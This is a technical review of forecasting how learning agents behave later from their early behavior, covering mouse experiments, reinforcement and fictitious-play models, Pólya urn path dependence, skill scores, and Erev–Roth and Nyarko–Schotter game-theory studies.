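# Forecasting where a learning agent will end up from its early behavior

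## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting a learning agent means watching the first part of its learning and predicting how it will behave after more experience. Economists do this with people who play games for money, psychologists with people who draw cards from decks, and AI researchers with programs in training. The *learner* is the agent whose behavior changes. The *forecaster* is the person, statistical model or AI system that makes the prediction. The *prefix* is the early part of the learner's record that the forecaster is allowed to see.

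Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to report whether a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen by turning a small wheel. Each correct report earned a drop of water. The task never changed, and 30 of the mice reached 70% correct, after a median of 19 days. In the first days the mice ignored the patch, and many favored one side, probably partly from an innate leaning and partly because that side had by chance earned them more water. A forecaster might see the first eight days of a mouse that leans left and have to predict what it will be doing at the end of its training.

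Many mice that leaned left early did not go on leaning left. Early left-leaners tended to learn what a patch on the left meant, and some never learned what a patch on the right meant. Those mice answered "left" when they saw a patch on the left and "right" otherwise, which worked just as well as learning both sides, since a patch that wasn't on the left had to be on the right. On the occasional trial with a blank screen, this rule made them go right. The early lean therefore carried information about behavior weeks later, but to use it, a forecaster needed some idea of how this kind of learning works.

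A forecaster could predict this mouse's next choice, its later path (say, its accuracy on each day from the ninth onward) or its *endpoint*, meaning its behavior at the end of the period in question. A forecaster who predicts one of these well may still predict the others badly. A strongly biased mouse's next choice is easy to predict, but that doesn't help predict when the mouse will start to use the patch. The choice of measure also matters, because one-sided and balanced mice ended up about equally accurate, so a forecast could get the final accuracy right and the final strategy wrong.

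Predicting an agent that has stopped learning is a different task. A *policy* is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, and much work on predicting agents takes the policy as fixed. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) predicted the next five moves of programs that had finished training on a box-pushing puzzle. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), the forecaster learns, but the reasoning model whose behavior it predicts stays the same. When the policy is fixed, old observations are as useful as new ones because they all sample the same policy. A learner's policy changes, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) writes it with a time index. The rule by which experience changes the policy may stay fixed, and the forecaster has to estimate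 or assume that rule. According to Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, early methods assumed fixed behavior to avoid this complication.

### Two rules of learning

In a *reinforcement model* the learner more often repeats actions that paid well. Each action i has a propensity v(i), which starts at some positive number and grows by the payoff whenever the learner chooses i. The probability of choosing an action is its share of the total:

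p(i) = v(i) / Σⱼ v(j)

*The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the formula to Harley's 1981 work on evolutionary games and, in economics, to Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995). A learner can follow it without knowing the rules of the game, or even that there is another player.

In a *belief-based model* the learner estimates what others will do and responds to that estimate. The classic case is *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951. The learner takes f(b), the fraction of past rounds in which the opponent chose b, as the probability that the opponent will choose b next. It then picks the action a that maximizes its expected payoff

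Σ_b f(b) · u(a, b)

where u(a, b) is what the learner earns by playing a against b.

The same record can lead to opposite forecasts under these two rules. Suppose the learner chooses A or B, the opponent chooses L or R, and the learner earns 1 if the choices are A and L or B and R, and 0 otherwise. After ten rounds, the opponent has played L six times. The learner has played A three times and won once, and B seven times and won twice. If both propensities started at 1, they are now 2 for A and 3 for B, so the reinforcement model gives B a probability of 60%. Under fictitious play, A has an expected payoff of 0.6 and B has 0.4, so the model predicts A with certainty.

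Certainty of that kind is awkward, since a single B would refute the model. Most modern versions therefore soften the choice with the *softmax* rule, also known as the Boltzmann or logistic rule:

P(i) = exp(λ·q(i)) / Σⱼ exp(λ·q(j))

Here q(i) is the value the learner attaches to action i, and λ measures how strongly the learner favors actions with higher values. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. With the values 0.6 and 0.4 from the example, λ = 5 gives A a probability of 73% and λ = 20 gives it 98%. The rule also works with losses. Pemantle and Skyrms point out in *Network formation by reinforcement learning* that the exponential keeps every probability positive even when a propensity falls below zero.

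Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, put both kinds of learner into this one frame. After each round a value moves a fraction w of the way toward the latest payoff:

q(i) ← (1 − w)·q(i) + w·payoff(i)

Their basic reinforcement learner updates only the action it took. Their version of fictitious play also updates the other action, using the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. This is the main difference between the two models, and in both a forecaster has to estimate only two parameters, w and λ.

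### How much of the future is still luck

Even if a forecaster knows the exact rule, the exact starting point and the complete record so far, many endpoints can still be possible.

Suppose a learner follows the proportional reinforcement rule and has two actions that each pay 1 every time and start with a propensity of 1. Neither action is better, but the learner will still form a habit. Its first choice is a coin toss. If it chooses A, the propensities become 2 and 1, and A now has a probability of two thirds. This process is known as Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black, and returns it with another of the same color. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the main theorem, which is that the share of red balls converges to a random limit. If the urn starts with a red balls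 and b black ones, the limit follows the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1)·(1−x)^(b−1).

A forecaster can apply the theorem at any point by treating the urn's current contents as its starting contents. After 7 choices of A and 3 of B, the propensities are 8 and 4.

| Choices seen | Long-run share of A | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that B ends up ahead |
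|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 7 A, 3 B | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 70 A, 30 B | Beta(71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.05 | under 0.01% |

No forecaster can narrow these spreads, however clever, because the luck that will decide the matter has not happened yet. What shrinks the spread is waiting. This is *path dependence*: accidents early in learning shape the endpoint, and they shape it more than later ones, since one more unit of payoff weighs less against a large total. (In this particular process only the counts matter. Seven As followed by three Bs lead to the same forecast as any other order.)

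This learner's choices have exactly the same statistics as those of an agent that never learns and only tosses a biased coin, whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the first toss. Nobody could tell the two agents apart from their choices alone. Inspecting the coin-tosser's internals would reveal its long-run share, which is already fixed, while inspecting the learner's would reveal only the numbers 8 and 4, which the forecaster already had.

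The urn's long-run behavior is also sensitive to small changes in the learning rule. If each choice adds a little to the other action's propensity too, the long-run share is no longer random and equals one half, even when the chosen action gains 1,000 and the other gains 1. If instead the old propensities shrink by a constant fraction each round, so that the learner gradually forgets, then by a theorem that Pemantle and Skyrms cite, it eventually chooses only one action forever. The same ten choices may therefore support a forecast of about two thirds, one half, or either zero or one, depending on details of the rule that ten choices could easily fail to reveal.

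The endpoint of a forecast has to mean behavior at a stated time, because the mathematical limit can take too long to reach. Pemantle and Skyrms studied groups of six simulated agents who repeatedly pick two companions each. Agents become more likely to pick those they have met, while the influence of old meetings shrinks by a fraction x per round. Pemantle and Skyrms proved that for any x between 0 and 1, a group of this size must eventually split into closed cliques. At x = 0.4, 994 of 1,000 simulated groups had split after a million rounds. At x = 0.3 only 13 had, and at x = 0.2 none, because the waiting time grows exponentially as forgetting slows. A forecaster who relied on the theorem would have been wrong about nearly every group with x at 0.3 or below, for as long as anyone was likely to watch.

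### One step ahead, or on its own

A *one-step forecast* predicts each choice from the true record of everything before it. A *free-running forecast* uses only the prefix. The model simulates a choice, draws the payoff, updates the simulated learner, and repeats these steps to the end. The whole simulation is usually run many times to give a spread of possible paths. A simulated learner may win where the real one lost, and *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action* notes that the two histories can then diverge completely.

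A poor model can score well on one-step accuracy. Suppose a learner rarely switches between two actions, A and B, and slowly comes to prefer A. The rule "90% chance of the same choice as last time" will predict its next choice very well. But if the rule generates its own choices, it picks each action half the time in the long run and never learns to prefer A. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* warns that a model can fit well and still miss the essence of the behavior, and recommends simulating the model to check.

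The two tests also give different results in practice. In the Iowa gambling task, a person makes 100 draws from four decks of cards, two of which pay more per card but lose money over time. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task*, reviewed comparisons of learning models on this task and concluded that a model's ranking depends on the data set and on whether researchers score its fit or its simulations.

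Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, ran both tests on Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. When predicting one step ahead, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average to the choices new people made, against 57% for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. They then let Centaur run on its own responses, which they consider a much stronger test. In a two-armed gambling task, its simulated players scored 54.1 on average and real people scored 52.8. The two groups match well, but this doesn't show whether Centaur could predict where a particular person would end up from their first few rounds.

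### Measuring skill

An error of five percentage points is excellent for a learner that is about to change a lot and poor for one that has nearly stopped. A score therefore needs a baseline, and the natural one is the *last-value forecast*, the prediction that the learner will go on exactly as last observed. The *skill score* compares the two errors:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the last-value forecast)

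A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the last-value forecast in accuracy has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. Suppose a learner is 55% correct at the end of the prefix and then scores 60, 70 and 80% on three later tests. The last-value forecast is 55% for all three, so it is off by 5, 15 and 25 points, or 15 on average. A forecast of 60, 65 and 75% is off by 0, 5 and 5 points, or 3.3 on average, so its skill is 1 − 3.3/15 = 0.78.

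In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the skill score from weather forecasting to language model training runs and show how to combine several runs into one score. In their example, the forecast's errors on two runs are 0.05 and 0.30, and the baseline's error is 0.20 on both, so the ratios are 0.25 and 1.5. They take the geometric mean of the ratios, so that halving the baseline's error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. The mean is 0.61, which gives a skill of 0.39. Adding up the errors before dividing would give a skill of only 0.125, so a skill score is hard to interpret without knowing which averaging method was used. The score is also undefined for a learner that never changes after the prefix, because the last-value forecast then has zero error and the formula divides by that error.

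A low score need not mean a bad forecaster. Go back to the urn after 7 As and 3 Bs. The best possible forecast of the long-run share is 0.67, and the last-value forecast is the share so far, 0.70. Measured in squared error, the forecaster who knows everything there is to know has a skill of about 0.06. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a relative of the skill score that allows for this, called *completeness*:

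completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The urn forecaster scores 1 on this measure. Outside such toy cases, the lowest achievable error isn't known in advance. It also depends on what the forecaster is allowed to observe. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines this irreducible error relative to a given set of observed features. For the coin-tosser above, adding one more feature, the coin's bias, would remove all doubt about the long-run share.

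These scores are meaningful only if the forecaster could not have tuned its model to the answers. Learning models have free parameters, such as w, λ and the starting propensities, and a model with enough of them can match even the noise in the data used to fit it. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) therefore tested separately how well a model describes an experiment when its parameters are fitted to that experiment, and how well it predicts the experiment when its parameters are estimated from all the others. Binz and colleagues fitted Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. Separating the data takes more care with AI systems, because one training run may branch off from another and share part of its history. Zhao and colleagues therefore put related runs either all in the fitting data or all in the test data.

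A different test holds back the later part of the same learner's record. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) estimated how noisy each participant's choices were on routes 1 to 5, then predicted that participant's choices on routes 6 to 10. This tests whether a person's parameters stay stable, but not whether the model would fit someone new. The mouse finding has so far not fully passed either test. Liebana and colleagues fitted their line relating early to late bias to the same animals whose late bias it describes, which shows that the two are correlated. A forecast would require fitting the line on one group of mice and then, eight days in, recording a prediction for another group.

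## Reinforcement models predicting play in games they were not fitted to

Erev and Roth tested learning models on held-out games, while the mouse finding still lacks an equivalent test on held-out animals. Erev and Roth gathered all the experiments they could find in which people had played a game with a unique mixed-strategy equilibrium for at least 100 rounds, and added a new one of their own, for a total of 12 games. To forecast play in each game, they estimated a learning model's parameters on the other 11 and then had simulated players play the whole game. This is a free-running forecast with an empty prefix. It uses the game's payoffs and data on how people learned in other games, but none of the play it predicts.

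### Equilibrium as the rival forecast

In some games no single action is safe to repeat, because an opponent who could guess it would exploit it. Ochs ran one such game in 1995, with these payoffs (Row's first, then Column's):

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. If Row always played A, Column would play B, Row would then switch to B, Column would switch to A, and Row would return to A. A *mixed-strategy equilibrium* is a set of probabilities, one for each player's actions, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, each player's equilibrium probabilities give the other player no reason to prefer either action. If Column plays A with probability q, Row earns 9q on average from A and 1 − q from B, which are equal at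 q = 0.1. If Row plays A with probability p, Column earns 1 − p on average from A and p from B, which are equal at p = 0.5. The forecast is that Row plays A half the time and Column plays A a tenth of the time.

Row's prize of 9 has no effect on Row's own equilibrium probability. If the prize were 900, Row should still play A half the time, while Column should almost never play it. The equilibrium forecast has no parameters to estimate and is the same for every round. A reinforcement model gives a different forecast for the early rounds. A payoff of 9 adds much more to Row's propensity to play A than a payoff of 1 adds to the propensity to play B, so Row drifts toward A, and Column gradually learns to avoid it.

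### Forgetting and experimentation

Erev and Roth's basic model is the proportional reinforcement rule, with one free parameter, the size of the starting propensities. Their extended model has two more. For a game with two actions, Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), in *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, write it like this:

q(k) ← (1 − φ)·q(k) + (1 − ε)·R  if the learner chose k

q(k) ← (1 − φ)·q(k) + ε·R  if it chose the other action

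R is the payoff minus the lowest payoff in the game, which keeps the propensities from turning negative. The *forgetting* parameter φ shrinks all the old propensities a little every round. The *experimentation* parameter ε gives part of the credit to the action the learner did not choose. The best fit to Erev and Roth's data had φ = 0.1, ε = 0.2, and starting propensities that added up to 9 times the average payoff.

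In a simplified version of Ochs's game, Row chooses A or B once per round, whereas Ochs had players choose how many of their next ten plays would be A. The average of Row's four payoffs is 2.5, so the starting propensities add up to 22.5, or 11.25 each. Suppose both players choose A and Row wins 9. Forgetting first cuts both of Row's propensities to 10.125. A then gains 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and B gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which brings them to 17.325 and 11.925. Row's probability of playing A rises from 50% to 59%. Under the basic rule with the same starting propensities, A would have risen to 20.25 and B would have stayed at 11.25, so the probability of playing A would have been 64%.

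With φ = 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight in about seven rounds. The propensities start at a total of 9 times the average payoff, and forgetting holds the total at around 10 times, so this learner changes about as readily in round 200 as in round 2. Under the basic rule, the total keeps growing and learning slows down. Experimentation keeps both probabilities between 20% and 80%, because no action ever gets more than 80% of the credit for a payoff. These limits prevent the permanent lock-in that forgetting alone can cause, and play may never settle. They also mean that Column's probability can never reach its equilibrium value of 10%.

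### The twelve games

Erev and Roth scored the forecasts by mean squared deviation. They divided each game into blocks of rounds and, for each block, squared the difference between the predicted and observed share of each choice, averaging the shares over everyone in the same role. They then averaged the squared differences over blocks and then over games. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games: A Simple Dynamic Model of Choice*, list the errors for each game. The table gives averages of these errors, multiplied by 100, so an error of 1.00 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

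| Forecast | Free parameters | All 12 games | Five games of the Suppes–Atkinson design | Other seven games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 3.57 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| Basic reinforcement | 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| Extended reinforcement | 3 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Probabilistic fictitious play | 4 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.06 |

For the three learning models, these errors come from one set of parameters fitted to all 12 games. When Erev and Roth predicted each game from the other 11, the basic model's error rose only from 1.00 to 1.02, so overfitting was a minor problem. They report that forgetting and experimentation also improved the predictions, as did the greater rationality of probabilistic (softened) fictitious play.

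Erev and Roth concluded that even the one-parameter model "robustly outperforms" equilibrium. The last two columns make that advantage look less robust. Equilibrium's large average error comes almost entirely from five games built on a design that Suppes and Atkinson published in 1960. In four of the five, players earned no money, and in at least two they did not know the payoff matrix, so they could not calculate an equilibrium. In six of the other seven games, equilibrium was more accurate than basic reinforcement. The extended model was still more accurate than equilibrium across those seven games, but by a much smaller margin.

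Many of the 12 games were also closely related. Three used the same payoff matrix, two others shared a different pattern of wins and losses, and three were versions of Ochs's game with different prizes. A model that was not fitted to one of these games had therefore usually been fitted to a very similar one.

### A learner that always picks what looks best

Sarin and Vahid used the same 12 games to test a model with no randomness in its choices. Like the softmax reinforcement learner, it moves the value of the action it took a fraction w of the way toward the payoff, but it always picks the action with the highest value. Starting values are random, between the game's lowest and highest payoffs, and w is the only free parameter.

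Such a learner still mixes its actions, because it repeats one only until low payoffs bring that action's value below another's. The best single w for all 12 games was 0.01, which makes the learner very slow to switch. If it values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and a loss pays 0, it takes 19 losses in a row to switch from A to B.

The model's error was 0.92 when fitted to all the games and 1.01 when predicting each game from the others, practically the same as the 1.00 and 1.02 of basic reinforcement. But the two models describe very different players. In basic reinforcement, a player makes a weighted random choice every round, while in the other model a player repeats one choice for long stretches and then switches. Group averages over blocks of rounds hardly distinguish the two, so predicting those averages well is weak evidence that either model describes how an individual learns.

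The scores don't support a ranking of the two models either. When Sarin and Vahid tried five other ways of drawing the starting values, the fitted error ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, a wider spread than the gap between the models. They also point out that the measure can favor one model with eight blocks and another with four. They therefore compared forecasts with choices round by round in two of the games. In Erev and Roth's own experiment, both learning models did far better than equilibrium. In a four-action game by O'Neill, equilibrium did best. A statistical test rejected its forecast for the row players in 9 of 105 rounds, compared with 32 for Sarin and Vahid's model and 30 for basic reinforcement.

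The best parameter value also differs widely between games, which a single pooled value doesn't show. When Sarin and Vahid let w vary between games, the error fell by half, to 0.43. The best value was about 0.01 or lower in most of the Suppes–Atkinson games and above 0.9 in four others, but a forecaster doesn't know which value to use for a new game.

### Games drawn at random

If experimenters choose which games to run, an average over those games reflects their choices. Erev and colleagues acknowledged this problem with the 12 games, so they drew new ones at random. Each game had two players with two actions each. For each of the four combinations of actions, one player had some probability of winning 4 cents, and otherwise the other player won. The researchers drew the four probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept the game if its only equilibrium was mixed. Players knew the probabilities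 and faced the same opponent for 500 rounds.

The researchers estimated the models' parameters from 30 games, each played by one pair, and tested the models on another 10, each played by nine pairs. Most of the models were the softmax versions of reinforcement and fictitious play with the parameters w and λ. Over all 500 rounds of the test games, the mean squared error was 0.0572 for equilibrium and 0.0274 for reinforcement. (These errors are not comparable with those for the 12 games, because here the researchers scored forecasts against each player's own average instead of the group's.) Experience-weighted attraction, a five-parameter hybrid of reinforcement and fictitious play, fitted the 30 games best but predicted the 10 test games slightly less well than plain reinforcement.

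Equilibrium was a poor forecast, slightly worse than predicting 50% for everybody. The 50% prediction would have had an error of about 0.055, calculated from the choice proportions that Erev and colleagues published. Equilibrium did better only in the last 100 rounds, when its error was about 0.067, compared with 0.072 for the 50% prediction. In *Minimax across a population of games*, Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016) found that equilibrium's errors in the same 10 games grew almost in proportion to the distance of its probabilities from one half.

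One of the games shows how this happens. These are the row player's chances of winning:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 74% | 73% |
| Row plays B | 20% | 87% |

In equilibrium, Row plays A 98.5% of the time and Column plays A only 20.6% of the time. B's advantage for Column is only one percentage point, and it exists only if Row almost never plays B. In the first 100 rounds, real row players chose A 80% of the time. Against such an opponent, Column wins 37% of the time with A and 24% with B, and column players chose A in 63% of those rounds. By the last 100 rounds they chose it 72% of the time, so they moved further from equilibrium with experience. A learning model can predict this shift because it responds to what the opponent actually does.

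### How many observations a forecast is worth

Erev and colleagues proposed comparing a model's forecast of how a person will play with a simpler forecast, the average play of m other people in the same role in the same game. The model's *equivalent number of observations* (ENO) is the m at which the two forecasts are equally accurate.

The formula follows in two steps. Let S² be the variance among people in the same role of the same game. The average of m people has an expected squared error of S² + S²/m, where S² is there because the next person will differ from the true average, and S²/m because m people give only a rough estimate of that average. Let M be the model's mean squared error, which also includes S². The two errors are equal when S²/m = M − S², so

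ENO = S² / (M − S²)

For reinforcement over the first 100 rounds, S² was 0.03204 and M was 0.0329, so the ENO is 0.03204/0.00086, or about 37.

| Forecast | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Normalized reinforcement | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Normalized fictitious play | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
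| Impulse balance equilibrium | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |

The "normalized" models make less decisive choices when payoffs have been variable. Selten and Chmura's impulse balance equilibrium contains no learning. It is a formula for the point at which a player's incentives toward each action balance, with losses counting more than gains. Its success late in the game shows that a model can predict better than ordinary equilibrium without describing how people arrived at their late play. It predicts less well in the first 100 rounds, where the reinforcement models are at their best.

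The gap between equilibrium and the other models is large enough to trust, but the highest ENOs are fragile because they are calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. Over the last 100 rounds, normalized fictitious play had an error of 0.0387 and an ENO of 107, while normalized reinforcement had an error of 0.0399 and an ENO of 25. With only 10 test games, that 3% difference in error could easily be chance. The ENO also depends on the people playing. Where everyone behaves alike, a single observation is very informative, so even an accurate model has a low ENO.

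The same number tells a forecaster how to combine a model with a small amount of data. If the errors of the two forecasts are independent, the best weight for the model is

ENO / (ENO + m)

Suppose a reinforcement model predicts that a player will choose A 60% of the time over 500 rounds, and nine earlier players of the game averaged 50%. The model's weight is 13.6/(13.6 + 9), or 60%, so the combined forecast is 56%. If the 60% were the equilibrium prediction instead, its weight would be only 8%, and the combined forecast would be 51%. With 100 earlier players, the reinforcement model's weight would fall to 12%.

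### Changing the kind of task

Random sampling justifies conclusions about the class of games sampled, but evidence from outside that class is mixed. Erev and colleagues also tried normalized fictitious play with parameters that Ert and Erev had estimated from people making choices without an opponent. The model still had an ENO of 9.9 over the 500 rounds.

Reinforcement models predicted less well when Bereby-Meyer and Erev changed only the level of the payoffs. Their participants guessed 500 times which of two colors would appear, one of which came up 70% of the time. Some earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, others 2 and −2, and others 0 and −4. Because the extended rule subtracts the lowest payoff, it predicts the same learning in all three conditions, but people learned more slowly when they could not lose anything. Erev and Roth could account for this with a version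 in which the learner judges payoffs against a reference point that shifts with experience. But that version also predicted a large difference in learning between payoffs of 6 and 2 and payoffs of −2 and −6, and Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) found almost none when they ran the experiment in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*.

### A forecast for the game, not for the player

All these forecasts use the payoffs of the game and parameters pooled over many people, but not the early choices of the person they predict. Two people in the same role of the same game get the same forecast, even if one has played A in every round so far and the other has never played it. The "observations" in the ENO are likewise other people's games, not the first rounds of that player.

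A forecaster who knows only the game can improve little on the reinforcement model. With equilibrium as the baseline and S² as the lowest achievable error, the model's completeness over 500 rounds is 0.94. But S² is the lowest achievable error only for a forecaster without information about individual players. It makes up 93% of the model's squared error and corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between people in the same role. The spread was 18 points in the first 100 rounds and 20 in the last 100, so 500 rounds of experience did not make the players more alike. Predicting where each player ends up within that spread requires information about that player.

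## Forecasting individual players from their choices or from their stated beliefs

A forecaster can predict an individual player's choices from that player's past choices or by asking what the player expects the opponent to do. Economists have tried both, mostly with one-step forecasts.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, put reinforcement and belief-based learning into a single rule, *experience-weighted attraction* (EWA). Each action i has an attraction A(i), which the softmax rule turns into a probability. The learner also carries a number N, which measures how much past experience stands behind the attractions. After each round,

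N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

A(i, t) = [φ·N(t−1)·A(i, t−1) + d(i)·payoff(i, t)] / N(t)

Here payoff(i, t) is what action i earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight d(i) is 1 for the action the learner took and δ for any other action, so δ sets how much *forgone payoffs* count. φ is the share of the old attractions that survives each round. (In Erev and Roth's extended model, φ was the share lost.) ρ is the share of the old amount of experience that survives, and it controls how far attractions can grow. If ρ equals φ, attractions are averages and stay within the range of the payoffs. If ρ is 0 and N starts at 1, N stays at 1 and payoffs accumulate, so attractions can grow far apart and choices can become nearly certain.

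With δ = 0, only the action taken earns any credit, and EWA is a reinforcement model. With δ = 1 and ρ = φ, it is a belief-based model, although beliefs appear nowhere in the formula. An example shows why. In this game, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's:

| | Player 2: Green | Player 2: Red |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1: Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

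Suppose φ and ρ are both 0.8, N is 2.5, and player 1's attractions are both 4.2. Player 1 chooses Red and player 2 chooses Green, so player 1 earns 3 and would have earned 6 with Green. N becomes 0.8 × 2.5 + 1 = 3, and Red's attraction becomes (2 × 4.2 + 3)/3 = 3.8. Green's new attraction depends on δ:

| δ | Attraction of Green | Attraction of Red | Chance of Green next (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
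| 0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 73% |

Suppose a learner with explicit beliefs thinks player 2 chooses Green 40% of the time. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 4.2. If the old belief counts as two observations, seeing player 2 choose Green once raises it to (2 × 0.4 + 1)/3 = 60%. The expected payoff is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 for Green and 3.8 for Red, as in the last row. Averaging the payoffs an action would have earned against past moves is the same as computing its expected payoff from the frequencies of those moves. If φ is also 1, all past rounds count equally and the rule is fictitious play.

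Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of the data from three sets of experiments and used them to predict the rest. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so a payoff that a player missed counted about half as much as one the player received. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both special cases, reinforcement and belief-based models, in favor of EWA, though belief-based models did better in some constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always have the same sum. According to the abstract of their 1997 working paper with the same title, reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief-based models but predicted the held-out data worse.

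By the time Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote *Behavioural Game Theory*, researchers had estimated EWA on about 40 data sets. It predicted more accurately than its special cases in many of them, but reinforcement did equally well in games with a mixed-strategy equilibrium. All the games in Erev and Roth's collection have such an equilibrium, and the exception is consistent with the result on the randomly drawn games, where EWA predicted slightly less well than plain reinforcement. The low estimates of δ in such games may be partly an artifact. Camerer and colleagues cite work by Wilcox, which found that fitting one set of parameters to people who learn differently lowers the estimate of δ.

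The estimates also varied a great deal from game to game, which is a problem for forecasting play in a new one. *The Economics of Learning Models*, by Ho, Camerer and Chong, therefore replaces the key parameters with functions of the player's experience. In this *self-tuning EWA*, only the softmax parameter λ remains to be estimated. Across seven games, it predicted behavior in new games as well as the original EWA did.

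### Paying players to state their beliefs

A belief-based model has a handicap in these comparisons, because it needs to know what the player expects and the experimenter usually has to guess this from the opponent's past moves. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, asked the players instead. Undergraduates at New York University played the Green and Red game above for 60 rounds. Before each choice, they wrote down the probability that their opponent would choose each color. A player who had given probability r to the color the opponent then chose earned, in cents,

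10 − 10·(1 − r)²

A report of 70% for Red paid 9.1 cents if the outcome was Red and 5.1 cents if it was Green. If a player believes that Red has probability p, the expected penalty for reporting r is 10·[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²], which is smallest at r = p, so an honest report earns the most on average. A cautious player could report 50% every time for a sure 7.5 cents, but Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of this. They kept the stakes low, at no more than $6 for all 60 predictions, so that nobody would play the game worse just to make their predictions more accurate.

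Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, fed the stated beliefs into a softmax model and compared it with EWA, reinforcement, fictitious play and a version of fictitious play that estimates how fast the weight of old moves declines. The last two models infer beliefs from past moves. The first score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of Red and the actual choice, counted as 1 for Red and 0 for Green, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The second score applies the same measure to changes from one round to the next. Lower is better for both scores. Each of the two experiments in the table had 28 players.

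| Model | Same opponent: choices | Same opponent: changes | Random opponents: choices | Random opponents: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.255 | 0.121 | 0.219 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.477 | 0.170 | 0.344 |
| Past moves, declining weights | 0.206 | 0.436 | 0.182 | 0.320 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.198 | 0.354 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.527 | 0.235 | 0.370 |

With a fixed opponent, the reinforcement model predicted choices barely better than a coin toss. EWA had about a fifth less error than a coin toss, and predictions from stated beliefs had half as much error as a coin toss. The players switched colors often, and Nyarko and Schotter describe the other models' predictions as a nearly straight line through the swings.

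The models' accuracy varied widely between players, which the averages don't show. For one player with a fixed opponent, the stated-belief model predicted every choice almost perfectly, while EWA had an error of 0.205. For another, the stated-belief model did no better than a coin toss, with an error of 0.249, and EWA did somewhat better, at 0.205. The stated-belief model beat EWA on both scores for 22 of the 28 players with fixed opponents and 17 of the 28 with random opponents.

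These numbers measure fit, since Nyarko and Schotter estimated the models on the same data they used to score them. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the result, though, because it would have helped EWA, with six parameters in this comparison, more than the stated-belief model, with two.

### Why stated beliefs differ from past frequencies

The more moves a frequency is based on, the less each new move changes it. After 40 rounds, one more move by the opponent can shift it by at most 2.4 percentage points, while the players' stated beliefs varied greatly from round to round. Discounting old moves lets the inferred belief change more, but the table shows that this closed only a small part of the gap.

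Players' choices were the best reply to their own stated beliefs almost 75% of the time, but to fictitious-play beliefs only about 55% of the time, where choosing at random would give 50%. On Nyarko and Schotter's main measure, the stated beliefs predicted the opponent slightly less accurately than past frequencies did, though they were more accurate on some other measures. This hardly matters for forecasting the player, because a player who wrongly expects Red will act on that expectation. A forecaster who replaces it with a better estimate of the opponent will predict the player less well.

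People also use more than past moves to form expectations. In *Belief Formation*, Hyndman, Ehrblatt and colleagues (2008) showed 91 observers a round-by-round replay of games between two earlier players and paid them to predict one player's next move. Observers tended to raise their probability for the move the player had just made, and raised it more if that move was the best reply to the opponent's. They also tended to raise their probability for the best reply when the player hadn't chosen it. The opponent's payoffs influenced their predictions too, an effect that no frequency count can capture.

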